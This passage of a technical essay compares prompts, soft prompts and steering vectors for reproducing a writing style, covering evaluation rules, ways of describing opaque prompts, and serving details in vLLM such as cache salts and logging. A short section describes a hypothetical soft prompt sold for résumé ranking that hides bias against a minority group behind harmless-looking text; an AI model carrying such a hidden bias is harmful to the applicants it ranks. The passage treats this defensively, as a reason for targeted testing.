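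4. **Test on new kinds of writing as well as new subjects.** *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that their effects weakened significantly on summaries and emails, after extraction from prompts that asked for a style. A vector or prompt from restaurant reviews should therefore also face an obituary and a letter to readers.
5. **Score the style, the task and the fluency separately.** Readers can judge the style by trying to pick out the real paragraph. The task score can count how many facts from the notes appear correctly in the paragraph. Before the test, the editor sets a minimum for the task and fluency scores, then chooses each method's best candidate for style among those that meet it. Zhu and Zhu used a similar rule when they compared steering durations, requiring the model to keep at least 80% of its normal accuracy.
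6. **Run the same test on a style that somebody can describe.** A written prompt can then compete with the five methods, and the difference shows how much a description is worth.
7. **Choose every setting before looking at the test scores.** This includes the steering strength, which is easy to adjust after seeing a disappointing result.

An invented example shows how breaking the last rule can change the winner. Suppose readers accept this many of 40 paragraphs from each candidate:

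| Candidate | Selection paragraphs accepted | Test paragraphs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, $\alpha = 1$ | 22 | 21 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 2$ | 28 | 24 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 3$ | 25 | 28 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 4$ | 19 | 20 |
| Many-shot prompt, first order | 27 | 26 |
| Many-shot prompt, second order | 25 | 25 |

The selection scores are highest for $\alpha = 2$ and the first order, and with those settings the prompt beats steering on the test by 26 to 24. Someone who picks the strength by test score instead will report $\alpha = 3$, where steering beats the prompt by 28 to 26. Choosing the prompt's order by test score as well doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best of four strengths is more likely to owe its score to luck than the best of two orders.

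Neither result would be conclusive. If readers accept about 65% of a method's 40 paragraphs, the number accepted has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40\cdot 0.65\cdot 0.35}\approx 3$, so chance could easily produce a difference of two.

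## Finding out what an opaque prompt does

When test scores are this close, many people would choose the prompt because they can inspect it. How useful that is depends on whether they want to read the words, predict what the model will write, or know the mechanism by which the prompt changes the output.

A person can read a prompt without knowing what it does or how it works. For example, a reader would not guess that *Kubrick, "The Shining* is a prompt for classifying film reviews. A reader can predict the effect of "Answer in one sentence", but can't learn from it how the model decides where to stop.

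Writers on prompting often treat these aims as one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes hard prompts as understandable to people and soft prompts as suited to the model instead. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) calls hard prompts "human-readable and thus easily interpretable", though it adds that AutoPrompt's results aren't readable. Its experiments, on soft prompts, show that the meaning of a text can differ greatly from the model's behavior.

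### Why the nearest words mislead

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary. Khashabi and colleagues tested whether the resulting text has to say anything about the task. They picked a text in advance, with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_k$, and trained a soft prompt $P$ of the same length to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(P) + \frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|p_j - e_{w_j}\|^2$$

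The task loss fits the examples, and the other term keeps each vector $p_j$ close to the embedding of its chosen token. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large corpus. These are the averages for GPT-2 Large with $\gamma = 0.01$, where overlap measures how closely the nearest tokens match the chosen text:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, tied to a chosen text | Overlap with that text |
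|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Question types | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt rated film reviews on the five-label scale but read as a line of program code. Texts that described the real task did no better than irrelevant ones; the relative loss of accuracy was about 1.5% for both.

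Nearest-token reading fails because many vectors share a nearest token. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and "nearest" means the highest dot product, as it did in these experiments. The vectors $(0.9, -0.4)$ and $(0.7, 0.6)$ then both read as the first token, but the model's layers receive different numbers and can respond differently. A deeper network can make greater use of such differences. On two-label film reviews, constraining the prompt to read as a chosen text reduced accuracy by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.2% for the largest. Very short prompts were harder to match to a chosen text, and with four tokens the overlap between the reading and the text stayed below 60%.

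These prompts came from a search that rewarded misleading text, so ordinary soft prompts may contain more clues. Even these prompts contain some. In one sentiment prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five labels. But a reader who didn't already know the task couldn't tell that clue from noise.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, use two criteria to judge a text reading of a prompt. The text is *faithful* if it captures what the prompt does, and *scrutable* if a person can understand it. Hard prompts are automatically faithful, because the text is the prompt. Replacing each vector in a soft prompt with its nearest token usually gives a text that is neither, because it is gibberish and loses the soft prompt's gain in performance.

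Patel and colleagues also tried to make hard prompts understandable by adding a reward for low perplexity to RLPrompt. With DistilGPT2 and five tokens, accuracy on film reviews fell from 81% to 71%, while the sample prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". When they rewarded only low perplexity, a 15-token prompt repeated "Info" over and over. Repetition makes text predictable but not meaningful, so perplexity is a poor measure of whether a person can understand a prompt.

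### Descriptions from the model's own processing

A soft prompt's effect depends on what the model computes from it, so a description based on that computation may be better than one based on the prompt's vectors. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced a method for this called InSPEcT.

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the activations at one layer.
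2. Write a second prompt that lists a few task descriptions, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by one placeholder token for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. Run the second prompt, but replace the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it has processed the soft prompt as a task description, it should write another description in the same format.

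Ramati and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with four classification tasks. One measure was the *class rate*, the share of the task's labels that occur in the description. If the labels are "positive" and "negative" and the description mentions only "positive", the class rate is 0.5. The best descriptions named every label. Soft prompts that were longer or had higher task accuracy generally had better descriptions. The published results leave out question-type classification, where both accuracy and descriptions were poor.

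Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to find shortcuts that soft prompts had learned. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI, such as "outside", occur unusually often with one label. When the researchers asked, in the second prompt, for the features used for each label, these words became more frequent in the output as training went on, while two control groups of words became slightly rarer.

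To see whether this matched the model's behavior, they took the examples that contain a biased word and compared how often the model predicted the associated label with how often that label was correct. If the model predicts that label for 70% of the examples and it is correct for 65%, the bias is 5 points. The bias was generally positive when the word appeared in the output and centered on zero when it didn't. So these descriptions helped predict behavior, but the evidence is a correlation, because nobody edited a description and converted it back into vectors to see whether the bias would disappear.

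A description can also mislead readers about the model's behavior. For film reviews with five labels, the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and Ramati and colleagues suggest that the prompts may not capture the full range of sentiment. But with those same prompts, the model labeled 55.4% of the "great" reviews as "great", a label the descriptions often left out.

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) found InSPEcT hard to use on new tasks. The result depends heavily on which two layers are chosen, and a 32-layer model has 1,024 possible pairs, most of which yield nonsense. On a new collection of classification tasks, the class rate was zero even with the best pair they found. They instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text, using a soft prompt and a written description for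 each of 539 varied language tasks.

They then used the translations as prompts on tasks the translator had not been trained on, and scored the outputs by word overlap with the reference answers. The translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions. The translations matched or beat a prompt with no information about the task in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

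The translator may not be the main reason the figure is as low as 32%. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 and the translations 0.22, but the true task descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks and somewhat more than the translations on the new ones. Most of the loss therefore comes from replacing the soft prompt with *any* short description. The soft prompts probably encode details from their 450 training examples that the descriptions don't mention, such as the usual wording of an answer.

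This is a problem for an editor, because a house style consists largely of such details. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that their translator learned to state what a task is but not how to solve it, because its training texts didn't explain how. A translator trained on descriptions has no examples of a style that nobody has described. Its output can also be fluent but wrong. For the task of classifying film reviews with five labels, it produced an instruction to sort sentences into invitations, requests for retweets, and information.

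### The plug-in test

Researchers can check a description of an opaque prompt by using it in place of the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues did this with new words they had trained for Gemma. They prompted Gemma to explain each word (*self-verbalization*), then replaced the word with the explanation (*plug-in evaluation*) and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's output and the training examples the explanation closed.

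The explanations came in two forms. For the short form, Gemma listed synonyms, and each one went into the request "Give me a … answer". For the long form, Gemma answered twelve questions, some about what such responses are like and others about what instruction would produce them. It answered almost the same questions without the new word, for comparison, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed both sets of answers into one instruction. The table shows the gap closed:

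| Concept | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The trained words averaged 92%, so the long descriptions recovered most of their effect. The descriptions did far better than the translations of Kongsomjit and colleagues, but most of these concepts can be stated in one plain sentence.

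Some of the synonyms were strange, such as "lack", which Gemma listed for the single-sentence word in an informal trial. The request "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average, which closes 65% of the gap. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, it cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a *machine-only synonym*, because it affects the model much as the trained word does but seems to people to be unrelated to it. "Lack" worked even though Gemma's own explanation, that the trained word is Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", was false.

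"Lack" is a clear example of a readable prompt from which a reader can't predict the behavior. It is an ordinary English word in a nearly grammatical sentence, so a fluency filter would probably accept it.

A high score on the plug-in test doesn't prove that the description is right, though, because the test can only detect differences that the score measures. The training examples for wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise incorrect responses. The long description calls for a randomly chosen word, a string of random characters, or a refusal to engage. Such responses are not correct, which may explain the score of 127%, but producing them is a different behavior from giving wrong answers.

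Another weakness of the synonyms is that they may partly reflect the word that training started from. For short answers, training started from the embedding of "accurate", and the trained word's synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". "Accurate" alone closed 27% of the gap, so most of the 36% that "exact" closed may not reflect what the trained word learned. For overuse of "like", the best synonym was "single", which was also the starting word. A fair test would subtract the starting word's effect.

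*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes a control of this kind, without which its translation of a soft prompt into an instruction would have looked successful. With a trained soft prompt in place, a vision-language model described the objects it was detecting in the training images, and a further pass condensed these descriptions into an instruction. Used without the soft prompt, the instruction scored 12.5 for object detection, as high as the best dedicated prompt search. But the same recipe scored 12.2 when the model wrote its descriptions without a soft prompt. The soft prompts themselves scored 14.7, so the descriptions recovered only 0.3 of a possible 2.5 points from them, which may be noise.

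### Is inspection a reason to prefer prompts?

The argument for prompting over steering on these grounds has three premises. A person can read everything that the method adds to the model's input. Someone who reads it can predict the behavior. And a steering vector allows neither. How well the premises hold depends on the kind of prompt:

| Method | Can a person read all of it? | Does reading it predict the behavior? | What can a person change by hand? |
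|---|---|---|---|
| Searched instruction | Yes | Often | The wording |
| Many-shot prompt | Yes | Partly | Which examples it contains |
| Garbled hard prompt | Only as a list of tokens | Rarely | Single tokens, with unclear effects |
| Soft prompt | No | No | Which vectors to leave out |
| Steering vector | No | No | Layer, sign and strength |

The argument is good but not conclusive for a readable instruction, since "lack" and the shortcuts in optimized instructions show that readers can be wrong. A many-shot prompt is fully readable, but the editor can't tell from its 120 paragraphs whether the model will copy their rhythm or their interest in restaurants.

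A garbled hard prompt is still text, so people can copy it, compare two versions of it, and keep it in an ordinary log, which is useful for approval and record-keeping. However, reading it mostly doesn't let them predict what it will do. Readers can recognize pieces of the request in some of these prompts, but Melamed and colleagues had to delete tokens one by one to find out which ones mattered.

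Neither premise holds for a soft prompt. Nearest-token text may be worse than no text, because readers can mistake it for an explanation. Someone who prefers a soft prompt to a steering vector therefore needs a different reason, such as a better score.

Reading a steering vector doesn't reveal what it does, because it is a list of numbers and its label is only a claim about its effect. Still, its user knows exactly where it acts and how strongly. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), for example, sets the length of the change as a multiple of the average length of the negative activations, so a multiple of 0.5 makes the change half as long as a typical negative activation. The user can halve the strength, reverse the sign, or measure the vector's cosine with another vector. A soft prompt has no comparable control for strength.

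However, knowing a steering vector's layer, direction and strength isn't the same as knowing how it works. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* confirms in experiments on five traits that many different vectors have the same effect, so we can't assume that the one in use is the model's own representation of the trait.

Researchers have also built tools that put activations into words, and these have much the same limits as the tools for soft prompts:

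- *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about activations inserted into its input, including differences between activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that such a model fails to put into words, so silence about a feature doesn't show that the feature is absent.
- *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generates example texts for a vector, and a judge then picks the vector's concept from ten candidates. On two sets of steering vectors, this worked as well as the strongest existing method and better than searching a corpus for examples. An editor has no list of ten candidates, but example texts could be useful for a style that has no name.
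- *VERS* (2026) uses one network to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. This resembles the plug-in test, except that it compares activations instead of behavior. The reconstruction accounted for 63% of the variance in the original activations, so the text lost a good deal.

Ease of inspection is therefore a reason to choose a readable prompt over steering, but only a weak reason to choose a garbled one. Soft prompts are no easier to inspect than steering vectors, and steering has a slight advantage because an editor can adjust its strength. If a description of a soft prompt passes the plug-in test, that description is itself a readable instruction, and the editor may not need the soft prompt. If every description fails, either the tools were too weak or the style has no adequate description, and the test can't show which.

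### An inspection procedure

The editor can examine any optimized prompt in four steps, and the same steps work for a steering vector.

1. **Describe.** Collect descriptions from more than one source. For a soft prompt, put a questionnaire to the model with the prompt in place and again without it. For any method, give another language model pairs of paragraphs written with and without the intervention, and have it list the differences. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* names its vectors this way. Comparing outputs can catch habits that a self-description misses. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that their description for overuse of "like" worked partly because Gemini noticed the word in Gemma's answers.

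2. **Plug in.** Give the description to the unmodified model and measure the gap closed on held-out paragraphs. Score sentence length, factual accuracy and variety as well as style, so that a description of a different behavior can't pass. Run the same test with the text that training started from and with a description made without the optimized prompt. Suppose the optimized prompt closes 80% of the gap, its description 50%, and the better control 40%. The description then accounts for only $(50-40)/(80-40)$, or a quarter, of what the prompt adds beyond the control.

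3. **Ablate.** Remove one token or vector at a time, or replace it with a neutral one, and repeat the measurements. If two vectors have the same effect, removing either may change nothing, so remove pairs too. A 20-vector prompt has 190 pairs, few enough to test with the likelihood of the held-out paragraphs. For a steering vector, vary the strength, reverse the sign, and compare it with random vectors of the same length. Ablation shows which parts matter, and it can contradict a description. If the description is all about short sentences, but one vector controls sentence length and removing it leaves most of the style score intact, the description has missed something.

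4. **Test on unrelated inputs.** Run the prompt on arithmetic, translation and factual questions, and look for changes that nobody asked for. A clean result on random inputs has limited value. If none of 300 inputs shows a problem, the true rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence. If a problem appears only for one kind of input that makes up a thousandth of all requests, 300 random requests will contain no such input 74% of the time. Khashabi and colleagues describe a case like this, in which a company sells a soft prompt for ranking résumés and shows its customers a harmless nearest-token text. The customers try a few résumés and never notice that the prompt disadvantages a minority group absent from their sample. To find such a problem, a tester has to write the inputs on purpose, for instance as pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

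## Access, review and maintenance in deployment

A prompt or vector that passes these tests is still useless if the team can't get it into the model. Companies that sell access to a model usually accept text, images and files and return text, sometimes with probabilities for the tokens the model wrote. Someone who hosts an open model can also compute gradients, submit embeddings and change activations. Some routes need more access for fitting than for everyday use:

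| Route | Needed for fitting | Needed at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompt | Text in and out | Text |
| Searched instruction | Text in and out, and a model to act as proposer | Text |
| Token search with rewards | Text in and out, or output probabilities | Text |
| Token search with gradients | Gradients | Text |
| Soft prompt | Gradients | Embeddings as input |
| Prefix | Gradients | Keys and values loaded at every layer |
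| Mean-difference vector | Reading activations, and changing them to choose the strength | Changing activations |
| Trained steering vector | Gradients and changing activations | Changing activations |

Gradient-based token search is the only method that needs access to the model's internals for fitting but not afterward. A team can run the search on an open model and paste the resulting string into a text-only service. They can't do this with soft prompts or steering vectors, because the service accepts only text and describing a vector in words usually loses much of its effect.

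A prompt optimized on an open model may fail on the service's model, since only some garbled prompts transfer. The service may also split the text into different tokens. For example, if the search picks the tokens "gar" and "den", the service receives "garden" and may read it as one token. The search can avoid this on the open model by converting each candidate to text and back to tokens, then discarding any whose tokens change. The service's tokenizer may still split the text differently, so the team should choose among the final candidates by the service's responses.

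### Which servers accept vectors

vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, accepts soft prompts but has no built-in way to steer. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes two ways to submit embeddings once the operator has turned them on. In a chat request, the caller can put embeddings between pieces of ordinary text, and the server adds the markers that separate the speakers. In a plain completion request, the server adds nothing, so the caller has to embed the markers and the user's text as well. A caller who embeds the markers and then sends a chat request gives the model two sets of them, which could make a good soft prompt look bad.

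Support also depends on the software around vLLM. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for NIM, its packaged model server, lists embeddings as available when NIM runs on vLLM, but not when it runs on the TRT-LLM or SGLang engines. In Dynamo, another NVIDIA serving system, embeddings take precedence over text in the same completion request, according to the Dynamo page also titled *Prompt Embeddings*. An editor who sent a soft prompt with the notes as text would apparently get a paragraph that ignored the notes.

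Steering a model in vLLM requires a plug-in. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads the steering method, strength, layers and vector location from a configuration file, though each request can override these settings. *vLLM-Lens* instead takes the vector with the request. Its developers used it to read activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 on four machines, so model size doesn't seem to be a barrier.

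### Batches and caches

A server processes tokens from many requests together, so a plug-in that added a vector to every activation at some layer would steer every response in the batch. *vLLM-Lens* avoids this by looking up where each request's tokens begin and end. Soft prompts are simpler because they occupy ordinary token positions. In AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, which covers Amazon's own AI chips, batching is unchanged, and the server only has to select either the submitted vector or a token's embedding at each position.

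There is little good evidence on how much steering slows a server. *vLLM-Lens* ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM while saving one layer's activations for every token, but its developers don't give a figure for steering, which doesn't require saving activations. Ko and colleagues build steering into the recorded sequences of operations that vLLM replays to save time, and describe the remaining overhead as small. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering framework built on vLLM, reports 11.4 times the speed of repeng, an older tool. Most of that speedup probably comes from vLLM, because repeng uses the slower Transformers library.

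Caching is a bigger problem for steering. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the server divides text into blocks, stores the keys and values of each full block, and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. It identifies each block by a hash of the block's tokens, the previous block's hash, and a few extras such as a LoRA's name or an image's content. vLLM also includes a soft prompt's embeddings in the hash, so different soft prompts don't share blocks.

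Steering vectors are not among the listed extras, so two requests with the same text have the same codes even if one steers layer 15 and the other steers nothing. Their stored keys and values above layer 15 should differ. Unless the plug-in prevents it, the ordinary request could reuse the steered blocks, and a user who never asked for the behavior would get some of it. The steered request could also reuse ordinary blocks, which would weaken the steering. Limiting the vector to generated tokens doesn't fully solve this, because vLLM also stores blocks of text that the model wrote, and the next turn of the conversation may reuse them.

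The team can keep the requests apart with a *cache salt*, a string that vLLM adds to the first block's code, which affects the code of every later block. Each combination of vector, layer, strength and steered tokens should have its own salt. The server then has to process and store the same opening text once for each salt.

If a many-shot prompt starts with today's date, every later block code changes at midnight and the server has to process all the examples again. Anything that changes should therefore come after the examples.

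A short instruction takes little memory even without caching. *On representation steering* estimates that 50 to 400 tokens of instructions add less than 5% to the stored keys and values once the context exceeds a few thousand tokens, and less than 1% beyond 16,000. These estimates fit the shorter prompts best, since 400 tokens are 2.5% of 16,000.

### Records, approval and rollback

A hard prompt is a string that anyone can store, but the server's log may not contain it. When request logging is on, vLLM normally records each request's ID, parameters and any LoRA. It adds the prompt's text or token IDs only at the more detailed debugging level. A team should keep each approved prompt in version control and record the prompt's version number in the team's own log with every call.

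The record of a soft prompt is a file of vectors. The team should store it with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) and note the model, the tokenizer and whether the vectors include the chat markers. For a steering vector, the team should also record the layer, the strength and the list of steered tokens. The configuration file in *vLLM Hook* holds most of this, but any request can override it, so the log must contain the values the server actually used. The layer number can be ambiguous because some libraries count the embeddings as layer 0 and others start with the first layer's output.

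A reviewer can approve an instruction sentence by sentence and a many-shot prompt example by example, though both still need testing. For a garbled string, a soft prompt or a steering vector, the reviewer can approve only the tested behavior. The approval should name the exact file, the model and the test results, and should lapse when any of them changes.

Two versions are easiest to compare when they are readable text. A reviewer can see, for example, that version 3 of an instruction dropped a sentence about humor. With a garbled prompt, the reviewer can see which tokens changed but not what the change does. A reviewer learns even less from comparing two soft prompts number by number, because training from a different starting point can produce very different vectors.

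A reviewer can compare the direction and size of steering vectors, but the strength alone is misleading. If version 1 has a vector of length 1 and a strength of 2, and version 2 has a vector of length 4 and a strength of 1, the strength has halved but the shift in the activations has doubled from 2 to 4. The reviewer should compare length times strength, and test the outputs whether or not the directions look alike.

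None of the five routes changes the model's weights, and Ostermann and colleagues regard such methods as easy to reverse. Reversal is easy for new conversations, because the team only has to restore the old string or file. But a conversation that started under the withdrawn version still contains the text produced under it, and the model may continue in the same manner. The team can end those conversations, and if it used steering, it should also change the cache salt.

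### What to retest after a change

| Change | Readable prompt | Garbled prompt | Soft prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New server or plug-in version | Spot check | Spot check | Compare with saved scores | Compare with saved scores; check layer and cache |
| New chat markers | Spot check | Retest | Retest; rebuild if it includes the markers | Retest |
| New weights or tokenizer, same width | Retest | Retest; search again if it fails | Refit | Refit and choose the strength again |
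| New width | Retest | Retest; search again if it fails | Refit; the old file doesn't fit | Refit; the old file doesn't fit |

The most dangerous change for a steering vector is a new model with the same width, because the old vector file still loads. A difference in width is hard to miss, and vLLM's developers warn that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server. New chat markers can affect a steering vector that acts on the first and last few prompt tokens, since those tokens are often the markers.

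Plug-ins make server updates riskier. *vLLM-Lens* reported that a similar tool, nnsight, worked with only one version of vLLM at the time. The release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0* list 594 code changes and a new default component for running models. That component had to gain support for prompt embeddings separately, and the current *vLLM Hook* requires it. A team that uses steering has to check that the plug-in still works before installing any update, including security fixes.

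Refitting a mean-difference vector takes little compute, but choosing its strength takes a lot. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* estimates that this usually requires hundreds of sampled responses per vector. A team that tests 14 strengths on 40 inputs for each of 12 vectors would need 6,720 responses each time the model changes. Training the strength with the vector avoids this sampling. The learning rates and starting sizes still need tuning, but only once for a given layer of a given model, since every vector there can use the same settings.

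### Eighty examples, with and without the model's internals

Suppose a museum has 80 wall labels by a retired curator, each paired with the notes used to write it, and wants new labels in the same style. Each pair takes 150 tokens. The museum uses a service that only accepts and returns text, and it sets aside 20 pairs for a final test.

The museum can put some or all of the other 60 pairs in the prompt, search for an instruction, or fit a string on an open model and send that string. Including all 60 pairs takes 9,000 tokens per call, or 270,000 tokens a day at 30 labels a day, so the museum has little reason to shorten the prompt.

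Most of the review is ordinary editorial work. The museum has already published the labels, but the notes may contain donors' names or insurance values, which would go to the service with every call. Someone has to remove these and any facts that are now wrong, since the model may copy them. An instruction found by search adds perhaps a page to read. The garbled string is short, but it needs the full set of behavioral tests on both the service and the open model.

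The museum doesn't control the service's model, so it should use a fixed version if the provider offers one. It should also run the same selection inputs every month and whenever the provider announces a change, keeping the 20 final pairs out of these checks.

The museum now hosts an open model, so every route in the access table is available and the notes stay in the building. Reusing the 60 pairs also takes fewer computing resources. Simultaneous requests can share one copy of the pairs' keys and values, which takes up about 1.1 GiB if the model stores 65,536 numbers per position, as Llama 3-8B does.

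However, the reviewer's list now also includes the weights, the tokenizer, the chat markers and the server version. Steering adds the plug-in, the vector file, the layer, the strength, the steered tokens and the cache salt. But none of these changes until the museum changes it, so a test result stays valid for longer than it would with a service.

The final test is too small to justify much of this extra work. If readers accept 65% of a method's labels, the standard error over 20 labels is about 11 points, so two methods with independent results would have to differ by about 30 points for the difference to be clear. Results from rotating the other 60 pairs would help, but a five-point lead over the many-shot prompt would still not justify using a steering vector. The museum should run the many-shot prompt on both models first, because the choice of model may well matter more than the choice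 between a prompt and a vector. It should move to a vector only if the vector's advantage is large, or if the prompt becomes too slow or expensive.

### Prompts and vectors from other people

An opaque file from a third party may work well on ordinary inputs and badly on rare ones, as with the résumé-ranking prompt. A supplier can cause this unintentionally. A vector fitted to biased examples carries the bias, and the supplier may never have tested the vector on the buyer's model or kind of input.

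Ordinary safeguards may miss the problem. A filter on incoming text can at least search a garbled string for forbidden words, but it can't search a soft prompt or a steering vector, because neither contains text. Filters on the model's responses still work. vLLM's developers advise operators to accept embeddings only from trusted users. The museum can follow this advice by storing the soft prompt on its own server and letting staff submit only text, which a small program combines with its vectors.

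Some formats for saving vectors can run code when a program opens the file, so a team should accept only formats that store nothing but numbers, and test the file on a machine without access to private data. Suppliers also take a risk if they initialized a soft prompt from their own examples, because its vectors may still be close enough to the original tokens for a buyer to recover parts of the text.

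A team with its own examples can often avoid these risks by fitting its own prompt or vector. It then knows which examples were used and can repeat the procedure when the model changes. A buyer who receives a prompt or vector without the examples and settings used to fit it can't refit it, and so depends on the supplier for every new model.
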